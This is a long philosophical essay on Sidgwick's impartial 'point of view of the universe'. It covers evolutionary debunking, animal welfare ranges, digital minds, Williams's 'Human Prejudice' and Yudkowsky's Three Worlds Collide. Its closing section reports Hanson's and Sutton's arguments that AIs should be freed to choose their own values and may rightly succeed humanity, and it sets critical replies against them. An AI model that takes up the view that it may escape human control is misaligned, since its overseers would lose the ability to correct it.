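Sidgwick believed that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them, and that his axiom reported a truth of this kind. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) asks how, if there are such truths, human beings could have come to know them. Natural selection pushed our ancestors strongly towards some judgements. A creature that took danger as a reason to go ahead, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. Selection worked first on simple inclinations, such as a chimpanzee's tendency to help one that has groomed it, and people's considered judgements later grew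 from these.

So it is no surprise that people nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Male lions often kill cubs that aren't theirs, and the cubs' mothers soon mate with those males. Street thinks that if we had evolved like lions, our considered morality would have been very different.

Anyone who believes in independent moral truths has to say how they relate to this history. If they have no relation to it, our values could match those truths only by luck, as a boat drifting with the wind and tides might happen to reach Bermuda. The alternative is that our ancestors survived because they grasped moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. On the simpler account, the judgement that one's children are valuable worked like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. It got parents to do things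 that left more descendants, which explains why it spread whether or not it is true.

Street rejects the reply that reflection could correct for evolution's influence on our values. She argues that "Rational reflection must always proceed from some evaluative standpoint". A person tests one value by asking whether it fits with others that she holds fixed for the moment, and evolution shaped those too. Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of creatures that value things. If so, the universe has no point of view for anyone to take up, because it has no attitudes. Street admits that her evolutionary story is speculative, and her argument is conditional on something like it being true.

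Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer tried to use this argument to support utilitarianism in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012). They agree that selection explains why people favour themselves and their families. But they argue that it doesn't explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, because a creature that acted on this belief would lose out to its more partial neighbours. Reason evolved because it was useful in general, and people can also use it to grasp truths that never helped anyone survive, as in mathematics. De Lazari-Radek and Singer set three tests for trusting an intuition. It should seem self-evident on careful reflection, other careful thinkers should agree independently, and it should have no plausible explanation in evolution or another process that doesn't track truth. They think universal benevolence passes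 all three and partiality fails the last. If so, Sidgwick's dualism would be resolved in favour of impartiality.

They had help from Sidgwick himself. Darwin had suggested that if people lived like hive bees, a mother would think it her duty to kill her fertile daughters. Sidgwick replied that this might cast doubt on particular common-sense rules but not on a principle as abstract as his, as Crisp (2025) reports in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, an article that borrows its predecessor's title.

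Crisp, an Oxford philosopher, thinks the same defence works for pure egoism. Natural selection would favour a mixture of self-interest and devotion to kin, so it explains the belief that one should care *only* about oneself no better than it explains universal benevolence. He also doubts that the world's traditions agree with Sidgwick as much as de Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest. The rules of kindness in Confucianism or Hinduism mostly concern people in particular roles or relationships, and are far from a requirement to add up everyone's good.

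Even so, Crisp has moved some way towards them. He imagines visiting one planet whose inhabitants throw away value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants sacrifice themselves for others without any thought of who benefits. He finds the first group less rational. Many people would agree, but the visitor in his example can already recognise value when she sees it thrown away, and Street asked how anyone learns to do that.

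### Why pain is the trouble

Universal benevolence requires people to treat everyone's good alike but, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer admit, doesn't specify what that good is. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues that this gap ruins their case. Nobody can act on the principle without some belief about well-being, and the first candidate is that suffering is bad. That belief has an obvious evolutionary explanation, since creatures that enjoyed being injured would have had fewer offspring.

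If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that our own children come first, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad. The ideas of the good life most likely to survive this test are ones that natural selection would never have favoured, such as ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that pain is obviously bad on reflection, wherever the belief came from, a mother can say the same about putting her children first.

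They had suggested that if evolution undermines every theory of well-being equally, no theory loses ground to its rivals. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is so great. If the members discover that someone brainwashed them all into thinking him great, they shouldn't go back to arguing about why he is.

Kahane advises utilitarians not to appeal to evolution. Someone who accepts the debunking argument and insists that values are independent of the creatures that have them may keep impartial benevolence, but must give up the claim that pain is bad. Someone who accepts that values come from those creatures may keep that claim, but will find strict impartiality hard to defend, because most of the creatures are partial. Kahane thinks the second position is more attractive, perhaps even to de Lazari-Radek and Singer.

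He seems right that evolutionary arguments can't undermine only the beliefs that utilitarians dislike. This doesn't disprove impartial benevolence or narrow its reach, since a belief that began with animals on one planet can still apply to a creature that feels pain on another. But Sidgwick claimed that an impartial reasoner needs no particular outlook, and his view guides action only through the belief that pain is bad and pleasure good. That belief comes from beings who can feel pain and pleasure, so a reasoner that cared about nothing could accept his axiom and have nothing to promote.

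### Living with the theory

Sidgwick approved of loyalty, honesty and family love because people who have them cause more happiness. In *The point of view of the universe* (Williams 2009), a lecture on Sidgwick first published in 1982, the English philosopher Bernard Williams objects that nobody can have these dispositions while thinking of them as ways to cause more happiness. A woman visits her friend in hospital because he is her friend. If she came to see the friendship as a device for raising total happiness, she would no longer have quite the same friendship.

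The theory therefore has to be kept separate from the dispositions, and Williams considered two ways to do this. The first puts them in different people. Sidgwick had allowed that utilitarians might have to act on some conclusions in private, teach the public something else, and keep this policy secret too. Williams compared such people to colonial administrators who govern a population by rules they do not share with it. The second puts both in one person at different times. She loves her friends during the day and, in a calm hour in her study, looks at those loves from the outside and decides what they are worth. Williams replied that she can't set her dispositions aside in the study, because they are much of what she judges with and much of what makes her life seem worth living.

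This describes Sidgwick's position well, but people do manage something like the calm hour. Surgeons generally avoid operating on their own children, and a rich man drawing up his will may ask how much good his money would do elsewhere. A utilitarian can also say that the axiom was meant as a standard for judging acts, not as a motive. Williams is more convincing about how often and how completely anyone could take up the universe's standpoint than about whether the axiom is true. He took his criticism further in "The Human Prejudice", which Singer answered.

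A charity has no friends to neglect, so his objection matters less there. Its problem is to find the numbers.

### The welfare range of a chicken

To treat equal amounts of welfare alike, we need to be able to tell how much welfare a hen has. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises people on how to do the most good with their money or effort, tried to estimate the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species, and Fischer (2023) presented the results in *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates*. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states it can be in, relative to the same distance for a human. A range of 0.5 means roughly that the animal's best and worst experiences are half as intense as ours. It doesn't mean that two of these animals are worth one person, partly because the figure ignores lifespan.

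No instrument can measure how intense a hen's pain is, so the researchers looked for traits that might go along with stronger feelings, such as unlearning a habit that no longer brings a reward, caring for young, or having some concept of oneself. They searched the scientific literature on more than 90 traits. Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how the team turned the findings into numbers.

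1. Reviewers rated each trait for each species on a scale from "likely no" to "likely yes", and a program turned each rating into a range of probabilities. "Likely yes" became 75% to 100%, and "unknown" became zero.
2. The program then drew each trait as present or absent, 10,000 times over.
3. In each round it added up the animal's traits and compared the total with a human's, on the assumption that humans have all of them.
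4. It adjusted the result for the chance that some animals experience more moments per second than we do, and multiplied it by the probability that the animal feels anything.
5. Finally it mixed the results of eight formulas and added a ninth model, which uses only the number of neurons. Each of the nine got equal weight.

The choice of formula greatly affects the score. An animal with half the human total scores 0.5 if the formula divides the animal's total by the human total, but 0.125 if it cubes both totals first.

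The first three columns of figures below are Rethink Priorities' published estimates. The last column shows estimates from the neuron model alone, as Duffy gives them.

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Neurons alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.0054 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.0024 |
| Octopuses | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 0.0054 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.00016 |
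| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 0.0000013 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 0.00016 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.000001 |

Changing the model changes the order of the species as well as the sizes of their ranges. Bees rank slightly above salmon in the published medians, while a model based on neurons alone gives a salmon more than a hundred times the range of a bee. The team finds it implausible that bees rank above salmon, but kept the result because it had no non-arbitrary way to correct it.

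### Ten people and a thousand hens

Suppose a donor can pay either for a treatment that gives ten people one extra year of healthy life each, or for moving 1,000 hens from cages to a cage-free barn for a year. In an illustration from Rethink Priorities, a caged hen is, on average, halfway between neutral and the worst state she can be in, and a cage-free hen is a quarter of the way. The move then saves each hen a quarter of the bad half of her welfare range. If the good and bad halves are equal in size, for hens and for people, each hen's gain in healthy human years is a quarter of her welfare range relative to a human's. For 1,000 hens, the total is 250 times that relative welfare range.

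| Model | Chicken's welfare range | Gain for 1,000 hens | Gain for 10 people | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published median | 0.332 | 83 years | 10 years | Hens |
| Neurons alone | 0.0024 | 0.6 years | 10 years | People |

The ranking flips where a hen's range equals 0.04, and the published estimate runs from 0.002 to 0.869. If her life can sink nine times as far below neutral as it can rise above it, with the same total range, she gains 1.8 times as much from the move. The ranking then flips at about 0.022, which is still well inside the estimate.

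In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) also doubts the trait-counting. Counting a trait as present or absent treats a shrimp and a bonobo as equally social. With 5,000 traits instead of a few dozen, more intelligent animals would probably score higher than others. He describes the project as mixing three models, one of which gives every species the same welfare range as a human. The 2023 estimates left that equality model out because critics could have accused the project of unfairly favouring animals. Including it would make the hens' total 250 years.

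In the comments on Brobin's post, Vasco Grilo relates these models by raising the ratio of chicken to human neurons, 0.0024, to some power. A power of 0 gives equality, and a power of 1 gives the neuron model. Grilo found that a power of 0.188 fits the ranges in the project's later book fairly well, which makes a chicken's range about 0.32. The donor should switch from the hens to the people if the power is above a threshold a little over 0.5, but it's hard to imagine an experiment that could test whether it is.

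Fischer, who led the project, agreed with Brobin's criticisms in the same discussion and called the models toy models that nobody should trust on their own. The original estimates were already labeled placeholders, and Fischer (2024), in *Weighing animal welfare*, gave different ones. But he thinks people should have low confidence in the alternatives too. His method starts by assuming no difference between species and accepts only the differences that evidence can justify. Someone else might start by assuming large differences and require evidence that they are smaller. With evidence this thin, the donor's decision may depend mostly on which side has to prove its case, and Sidgwick's axiom doesn't settle that.

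### What the sum needs, and what it loses

The calculation is possible because it assumes hedonism, the view that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. This gives the donor one kind of good, measured in one unit, that occurs in both people and hens. Rethink Priorities also assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, which is Sidgwick's axiom again.

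The team estimates that rejecting hedonism would cut the figures for animals by about two-thirds. The hens would still gain about 28 years, compared with 10 for the people. But this estimate only covers theories that measure the other goods in a human life on the same scale as pleasure and pain. Suppose one of the ten patients would spend her extra year finishing a book or teaching her daughter Welsh. Someone may think this differs in kind from a hen's relief, and that relief for any number of hens would neither equal it nor fall short of it. Korsgaard refuses to add up goods across creatures at all, so she would have no use for a more accurate welfare range.

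Utilitarians who add up experiences also leave out part of what some people say they want. They count the survival of French in Quebec, or a society that keeps God's law together, only for the satisfaction people get from it, so a pill that produced the same satisfaction would do just as well. They give no weight to a program that reasons but feels nothing, however badly its plans turn out. Utilitarians who count the fulfilment of preferences instead of pleasure can include such a program, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the problems this creates.

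### When minds can be copied

A farmer can already change total welfare by breeding more hens, and someone who could copy a program that has feelings could change it in an afternoon. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds, meaning programs that have experiences, could turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do. They could reproduce as fast as anyone could supply hardware, live on less, and think and feel many times faster than we do. Their designers might also give them more intense pleasures and less boredom. Shulman and Bostrom call such minds super-beneficiaries. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a similar "utility monster" that gets so much more out of everything than anyone else that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it.

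The donor's third option is to run 1,000 copies of a program whose feelings are as intense as a human's and which runs a hundred times as fast. In one calendar year, the copies would together live through 100,000 years of happy experience, against the patients' ten. The donor may doubt that the program feels anything. Rethink Priorities handles such doubt about animals by multiplying an animal's welfare range by the probability that it is sentient. If the donor does the same and gives the program a one in a thousand chance of feeling anything, the copies still come to 100 years, more than the patients' ten.

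Some experts think this could become a practical question fairly soon. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, found that the median respondent gave a 20% chance that digital minds would exist by 2030. Many respondents expected that within a decade of the first digital mind, such minds together might have as much capacity for welfare as billions of humans.

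The sum also depends on whether a thousand identical copies have a thousand experiences or one. In the earlier example of the copied programs, treating copies as a single mind was a decision about scope. If the programs can feel, it determines how much happiness there is. If each copy counts, whoever owns the most computers controls the result. If identical copies count once, a programmer can add a trivial difference to each copy, such as a faint hum that only it hears, and the number of experiences rises from one to a thousand. Bostrom has argued that a duplicate brain has its own experience, even if it is exactly like the original's. Rethink Priorities faced the same puzzle with animals, since some people suspect that a large brain contains many conscious subjects. The team left that possibility out of its calculations as too controversial. Sidgwick's axiom that every individual's good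 should be treated alike doesn't help us find out how many individuals there are.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise. If digital super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans the remaining 0.01%, they would do almost as well as if they had everything, and humans could also do very well if society had grown rich enough. Most people would probably prefer this to leaving humans with nothing. But someone who wants only the largest total well-being would regard the humans' 0.01% as a small waste, and would need another reason to give it to them, such as a promise to the people who were already there.

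## Two stories of well-meaning aliens

Shulman and Bostrom hoped that digital minds would leave humans a small share of the world. Bernard Williams and Yudkowsky each imagined well-meaning aliens with the power to decide what happens to us. Williams's aliens decide that the world would be better without us. Yudkowsky's aliens want us to join them after some alterations. In both stories, humans object but can't accuse the aliens of selfishness.

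### Fair-minded visitors

Williams gave a lecture called "The Human Prejudice" at Princeton in 2002, and it came out as an essay in 2006, after his death. He was answering philosophers such as Singer, who hold that putting humans first merely because they are human is "speciesism", a prejudice like racism or sexism. Near the end, he turns to science fiction.

Hollywood usually makes it easy to choose a side. The aliens in *Independence Day* come to kill everyone and strip the planet, so the audience has little reason to wonder whether they have a point. Yet The Daily Princetonian's *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002), a response to the lecture, describes these invaders as living peacefully with one another while treating other planets as a resource, which is roughly how humans behave at their best.

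Williams's visitors are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They have studied our history and concluded that our prejudices are beyond reform, and that things in this part of the universe will not improve until we are gone. Williams claims only that sensible aliens might think this, and that a person who judges from a strictly impartial standpoint might have to agree. Some humans would then feel bound to help the aliens. Williams thinks the only question left to ask these people is "Which side are you on?"

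The visitors' verdict is closer to ordinary moral philosophy than it sounds. Williams thought that if anyone really took in all the suffering on Earth, and acted on that alone, they would annihilate the planet.

*Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post on Speaking of Research, a blog that defends animal experiments, tells an easier version of the story. It imagines that a superior species, the Gorgons, might want to experiment on humans. It argues that a moral species wouldn't do so, because all moral agents are equal, and that we would have to ask whose side to take only if the Gorgons turned out to be malevolent. This rule suits the blog's case because it protects humans but not laboratory monkeys. It also wouldn't help against Williams's visitors, who have thought hard about morality and still want to get rid of us.

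### Important to whom?

Williams rejects the belief, held by many Europeans for centuries, that humans have a special place in the scheme of things. Christians could support this belief by pointing out that God had become a human being and not some other creature. Williams argues that if the universe has no point of view, nothing, including us, is important or unimportant from its point of view, so humans cannot fall short of a cosmic standard. Humans still matter a great deal from our own point of view.

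Williams then uses this to answer the charge of speciesism. He thinks the critics suppose that anyone who puts humans first must believe that humans are more important, full stop. He replies that the preference need only express that humans are "more important to us, a fact which is hardly surprising". When firefighters hear that a human being is trapped in a burning building, they don't ask what is so special about humans. Williams suspects that the critics themselves believe in a cosmic standpoint. According to a description of the lecture in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that their view involves an attempt "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

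A philosophy teacher replies in a set of notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, that the critics need no such standpoint. A person who thinks a pig's pain matters as much as a child's is also judging from a human point of view, because people have no other. The teacher also questions the burning building example, since people would probably make less effort to rescue someone they knew was permanently unconscious. If so, being human isn't all that counts.

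The first reply seems logically right. Korsgaard shares Williams's premise that importance is always importance to someone, yet she refuses to rank humans above other animals. So the premise alone can't establish that humans may put themselves first. Williams refutes one argument against human privilege but doesn't supply an argument for it. He thought he didn't need one, because he held that this sort of loyalty doesn't need justification. But he didn't think it excused cruelty. On his view, the official at the reservoir may put the townspeople before the cattle without proving that people matter more in some absolute sense, but she may not ignore the cattle's thirst.

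### Does the same reasoning excuse racism?

Suppose a town councillor wants white residents to get water first. He says only that white people are more important to *him*, and makes no claim about their importance to the universe. If Williams may favour humans on these grounds, it isn't obvious how he can object to the councillor.

Williams answers that the two preferences have different structures. "She's a human being" works as a reason on its own. Racists seldom give "he's white" as their only reason. They usually add the false claim that other races are less intelligent or less honest. If they feel they need this claim, perhaps even they don't see skin colour as a reason.

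Julian Savulescu, an Australian philosopher, thinks Williams underestimates the similarity. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) describes his objections and defends Williams against them. One is that Williams relies on internalism, the disputed theory that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what she already cares about. Another is that species membership is arbitrary. Savulescu was interested in how we should treat people enhanced by technology beyond the human range. If parents altered their children's genes over several generations until biologists counted the descendants as a new species, hardly anyone would think that the last generation had lost its claim on us.

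Some racists appeal only to loyalty. The councillor may drop every claim about intelligence and say that he is siding with his own people. Williams's point about false claims doesn't apply to him, so Williams has to explain why people can defend loyalty to their species but not to their race. He could say that the black residents share a town with the councillor and can argue with him in words he understands. But the visitors in the story could also move in and argue with us, perhaps better than we can. A human who gives the councillor this answer must accept that the visitors have a claim to be heard too.

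Singer replies that people ask "Which side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts to silence anyone who doubts that their own side is behaving well. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever have to remove our species to prevent much greater misery and injustice. But if that were so, he says, we should set aside the instinct to back our own species and take the side that does what is right.

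Williams would ask from what standpoint Singer decides what is right. The question is fair, but it has answers. A German who helped the Allies in 1943 could say he was on the side of a better Germany, or of humanity, and neither answer requires taking the point of view of the universe. A human who helped the visitors couldn't appeal to humanity, but she could say she sided with everyone who hates injustice, wherever they come from. That might be a bad side to choose, but she wouldn't contradict herself by choosing it.

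Cora Diamond, an American philosopher, thinks that critics such as Singer have misread Williams. She connects the essay with his lifelong criticism of moral theory, which also lay behind his attack on Sidgwick. Her earlier work helps explain why "human" might be more than a biological label. In 1978 she pointed out that people don't eat amputated limbs or the victims of car crashes, although doing so need not harm anyone's interests. Part of what we mean by a human being is someone who is not food. We learn this through naming babies, sitting down to meals and burying the dead, not from a list of human abilities. Diamond thought people could also come to see animals as fellow creatures, and she didn't use this idea to belittle them.

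If she is right, Singer's question about which property makes humans special rests on a mistake about how the concept works. Her argument is a good defence of ordinary human loyalty against the demand for a property that justifies it. It helps little with the visitors, who presumably have their own customs about meals and funerals and their own word for what they are.

### The people who eat their children

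Yudkowsky published *Three Worlds Collide* online in eight parts in early 2009, and Carlsmith later drew on it when writing about AI. Yudkowsky wrote it partly to illustrate naturalistic metaethics, the view that moral judgements concern natural facts and need no separate moral substance. He described it as "widely popular and widely criticized".

In the opening part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, a human ship goes to look at an exploded star and finds an alien ship there, whose crystalline crew send the humans a huge archive of their literature. The humans learn that each parent has about a hundred children and that the adults eat nearly all of them. The children can talk and protest as their parents swallow them, and their brains take about a month to die.

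The humans' specialist in alien psychology works out how the aliens came to eat their children. Their ancestors had many young at once, as fish do, and kept them all in common pens, but couldn't grow enough food for them. Tribes that thinned out the young raised stronger survivors, and they punished any parent who spared a child. Honour, friendship and loyalty to the tribe grew out of the same emotions that drove this practice. The aliens' word for "good" literally means "to eat children". They later had the technology to limit themselves to one child each, but chose not to.

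The Babyeaters, as the crew call them, also try to persuade the humans to join in, using arguments they believe any intelligent species should accept. They say that if humans had hundreds of babies and ate most of them, natural selection would work faster and humanity would last longer. A human officer asks whether they have ever tried having thousands of babies to speed up selection further. They haven't, because they had been eating their children for millions of years before they heard of evolution. As people often do, they looked for a neutral argument that supports what they already believed.

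### The people who can't bear pain

A third ship arrives, carrying aliens whose name for themselves translates as the Super Happy People. The Superhappies think perhaps fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans and share thoughts and feelings directly when they have sex. They have eliminated bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble, and have no crime or war. They feel what others feel, so most of their crew are disabled by grief when they learn about the Babyeater children. They then discover that humans could have stopped suffering but didn't.

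Akon, who commands the human ship, tells the Superhappies that humans chose to live this way. Their spokeswoman answers that her people value this choice less than his do. She adds that human children haven't chosen it, and that a child with a broken finger has no theory about what pain contributes to a life and only wants it to stop. The humans had just made the same argument about the Babyeater children, who run from their parents.

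Her people propose to "combine and compromise the utility functions of the three species" (quoted in All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*). A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how strongly someone prefers it. All three species would change, and each would receive compensation for what it gave up.

- The Babyeaters would go on eating their young, but only before the young became conscious. The young could still run and scream, with nobody inside to suffer.
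- The humans would give up pain, embarrassment and heartbreak, and would take on a version of baby-eating.
- The Superhappies would learn to make art and jokes that humans enjoy, and would also start eating babies that feel nothing.

The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies prepare to change them by force. Akon accepts on behalf of humanity.

Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending" the bargain goes ahead. He promised to make the other the "True Ending" only if a reader thought of it first, and readers did. In that ending the Confessor, an officer who guards the crew's sanity and has sworn never to command, knocks Akon out because Akon would keep his word. The crew fly back to the colony of Huygens, the only known link between Earth and the aliens, and make its sun explode. The colony's fifteen billion people get three hours and forty-one minutes' warning, far too little to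 evacuate most of them. The Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters and rescue their children, but can no longer reach Earth through Huygens.

### An offer that no one may refuse

The Superhappies and Williams's visitors both have answers to all four choices, though Yudkowsky leaves one of the Superhappies' answers vague.

| | Williams's visitors | Superhappies |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Everyone in this part of the universe, humans included | Every member of the three species, children included |
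| Goods | Whatever our prejudices prevent | Pleasure, truth, peace and freedom from pain, plus some of what the others value |
| Weights | Humans count, but the gain from removing them is larger | Unstated |
| Conflict rule | Remove those who can't reform | Change everyone until all three can live together, by force if necessary |

By most standards the Superhappies are remarkably cosmopolitan. They count every person in the story, though one reader asked why they had overlooked cats, chimpanzees and dolphins, and they alter themselves for strangers, which few human cosmopolitans have offered to do. Readers still disagreed sharply about them. One commenter on the fifth part, *Three Worlds Decide*, calls the deal preposterously one-sided, since the humans would give up their identity for art and jokes worth almost nothing to them. But according to All The Tropes, preferring the Normal Ending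 is one of the most common reactions, because the Superhappies explore, learn and make friends, unlike rats pressing a lever for pleasure. Blog comments are not a survey, and they come mostly from the author's regular readers, but they show that people can read the same story and see the offer as either a gift or a conquest.

Suppose the humans and the Superhappies each have 100 points to divide between two issues. The humans give 70 to keeping their capacity for pain and heartbreak, and 30 to having the Superhappies make good art. The Superhappies give 90 to ending human suffering and 10 to staying as they are.

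| Outcome | Humans | Superhappies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Only the humans change | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the Superhappies change | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Both change | 30 | 90 | 120 |

Adding up the points favors having both sides change, as the Superhappies propose. That leaves the humans with 30 points instead of the 70 they would have had if nobody had ever found them, so the art compensates them only partly. Under a rule that no deal may leave either side worse off than no deal at all, nobody changes. If each human point counted a third more than a Superhappy one, the best total would come from changing only the Superhappies. Utility functions don't come with an exchange rate, because doubling all of a person's numbers changes none of her choices. Someone has to set the rate, and in the story the stronger party drafts the deal.

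The main problem is the conflict rule rather than the weights, since a Superhappy could defend equal points and still face the objection. If aliens with the same scope, goods and weights offered to remove pain only from adults who asked, hardly anyone would call that conquest. Several of the readers suggested something like it, including a switch that would leave pain off by default but let people turn it back on.

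The rule also decides which side has to change. The Superhappies suffer because they feel human pain, and they say that if they ever met a species they couldn't repair, they would alter their own sympathy so that it no longer hurt. A reader of the third part, *Super Happy People*, noticed that they hadn't already done so because it would complicate a simple faculty. Humans could give much the same reason for keeping pain, since nobody knows how to remove it without disturbing other things people value, but the Superhappies accept this kind of excuse only from themselves.

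### Where leaving people alone runs out

A contributor to TV Tropes, a wiki about the conventions of fiction, thinks the dilemma arises only if everyone has to be the same. The Babyeaters could eat babies, the Superhappies could be happy and the humans could be moderately unhappy, each within their own borders. This is a decent rule for three sets of adults. But Babyeater children live inside those borders too, so leaving their civilization alone means leaving them to be eaten. Non-interference gives the civilization the moral priority that the Superhappies give to the child.

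The humans are also willing to interfere with other species. Their crew's best suggestions for the Babyeaters include altering the children's minds, sterilising the adults, and killing most of those who resist while imprisoning enough of them to preserve their culture for the young. Someone points out that the Superhappies might apply the same plan to humanity. Akon won't fire on the Babyeaters because they haven't fired on him, and because he would like a universe in which the strong show that restraint. One reader made a similar case against war, asking how we would want the next, stronger species to deal with us. This restraint is a sensible precaution for the humans, but it doesn't help the Babyeater children, who never agreed to it.

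So the humans can't object to the Superhappies' use of force in general. They have to say that dying slowly inside your parent is so much worse than a broken finger that it justifies force and the finger doesn't. I think that's true, and nearly every human would agree, but it is a judgement about goods, not a neutral rule about interference. The Superhappies agree that one is worse than the other, but they don't think the lesser pain is worth keeping. The clash over adults is about the conflict rule, and would mostly disappear if they could say no, but the clash over children is about goods, because somebody has to decide for them what a good childhood contains.

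The Confessor tells Akon that the aliens' views are no evidence that humanity has gone wrong. The Babyeaters pursue what is babyeating and the Superhappies pursue what is superhappy, and neither is trying to answer the human question about what is right. This is close to Williams's thought that there is no authority above the species to judge between them. It also means the Superhappies make no mistake by their own standards when they come to fix us.

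Their willingness to compromise would also cause trouble for the Superhappies themselves. A reader wondered what would happen if they kept meeting new species. If they averaged their values half and half with each newcomer, then after ten meetings their original values would make up one part in 1,024 of the mixture. The first species' values would make up the same share, while the tenth's would make up half, so the result would depend on who arrived last. Weighting each species by its population would avoid this, but it would let whichever species bred fastest dominate the mixture.

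### Human beings or human ways

Williams's question is easier to answer in his own story than in Yudkowsky's. If Williams's visitors remove us, the human way of life disappears too, so anyone who sides with humanity is defending both. In Yudkowsky's story, the Superhappies would spare every human being but end the human way of life, while the crew who blow up the star save that way of life but kill billions of people. Either ending could be defended as siding with humanity, though someone on Huygens without a seat on a ship might reasonably say that the crew have chosen the other side.

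Williams's defence of people's sense of their ethical identity as a species supports the crew less than it might seem to. He was defending a loyalty that people feel towards other people, the kind that leads firefighters to enter a burning building, and killing a planet full of people would be an odd way to express it.

It's also unclear which way of life the crew are saving. The humans in the story have legalised rape and laugh at the old law against it as prudish. The Confessor, born on Earth some five hundred years earlier, says that his generation nearly overthrew the government over the change. He now sees the younger people's world as the one his generation had hoped for, and accepts that he should never make decisions for them. Most readers today would find these humans' views on consent even worse than the Superhappies'.

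The old people put up with a change they thought monstrous because their own children had made it. When the Superhappies propose a change that would at least end people's suffering, the Confessor kills himself and most of a planet's population to prevent it. Someone who shares his loyalty can argue that a people may change itself in ways that outsiders may not impose, as Quebec's francophones might argue about their language. That defence depends on who makes the change, but a descendant who dislikes the result is no better off than if conquerors had imposed it.

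## The paperclip maximizer and the people who fear it

The crew in Yudkowsky's story blew up a star to stop well-meaning strangers from changing humanity. Outside fiction, Yudkowsky is best known for arguing that nobody should build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, without first getting its values right. He co-founded an institute for research on AI alignment, which aims to give AI systems goals that people would endorse. Some critics find this view parochial. If a Roman emperor had tried to fix Roman values for every later civilization, most people today would be glad that he failed, and the critics don't see why humanity should have a better claim over its successors.

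### Heirs who think differently

The economist Robin Hanson has made this charge for years. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he calls AIs our artificial descendants and says we must free them to choose what they will become. He was more personal in Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview from about ten years after his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He says human values have changed so much over history that he doesn't put much stock in the future sharing his own. He wants humanity to grow in capacity, wisdom and extent, as long as its members are about as content as most humans have been, or find their lives about as meaningful. "Let's just have the usual sort of lives we've always had," he says, but many more of them.

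In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a longer version of the argument from conversations that Hanson recorded with other writers on AI. Lantz designed *Universal Paperclips*, a game in which the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips and then has to fight its own offspring. In his retelling, Hanson argues that people have moved far from their ancestors on gender, family, work and religion, and that their descendants would keep drifting even without AI. Hanson thinks someone who accepts that drift but dreads AI descendants is showing partiality, a strong preference for one's own side of a line. He compares this to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case the emigrants grow rich and outnumber those who stay. He also doubts that AIs would turn out so strange. Companies will want to sell AIs that act as if they share their customers' values, and he expects AIs to acquire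 those values much as children do, by having to act on them.

Hanson thinks it would also be unfair to control our descendants, since we chose for ourselves what to become. He imagines the engineers of 1960 deciding what every later computer could be like. They would have done it badly, but if they had only ruled out computers that electrocute their users, they would not have been unfair to anyone. The question is whether alignment researchers want to decide what our descendants can be like or only to rule out harmful ones.

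Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped invent reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, is more enthusiastic than Hanson. *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) describes AI as possibly the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, which people should embrace with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Sutton gave four reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no single authority runs the world, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. Patel accepts all four, but they don't settle whether the result would be good.

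Sutton asks people to step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe". He sees four great stages: dust that forms stars, planets, life, and now designed things that can themselves design. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can change it. Sidgwick used almost the same phrase to show that everybody's good counts equally, but Sutton uses it to admire the transition from copying to design. Williams's objection applies to both of them. If the universe has no point of view, it doesn't prefer designers to plants, or plants to dust, so the preference for what is interesting must be Sutton's own. He comes close to saying so when he says that whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified because they aren't us feels to him like a choice.

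Patel answers that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human too, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing over power. Sutton replies that humanity's record is far from perfect, and that people who think the present is bad will be more open to change. Patel says a Russian under the last tsar could agree with that and still want to know what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it.

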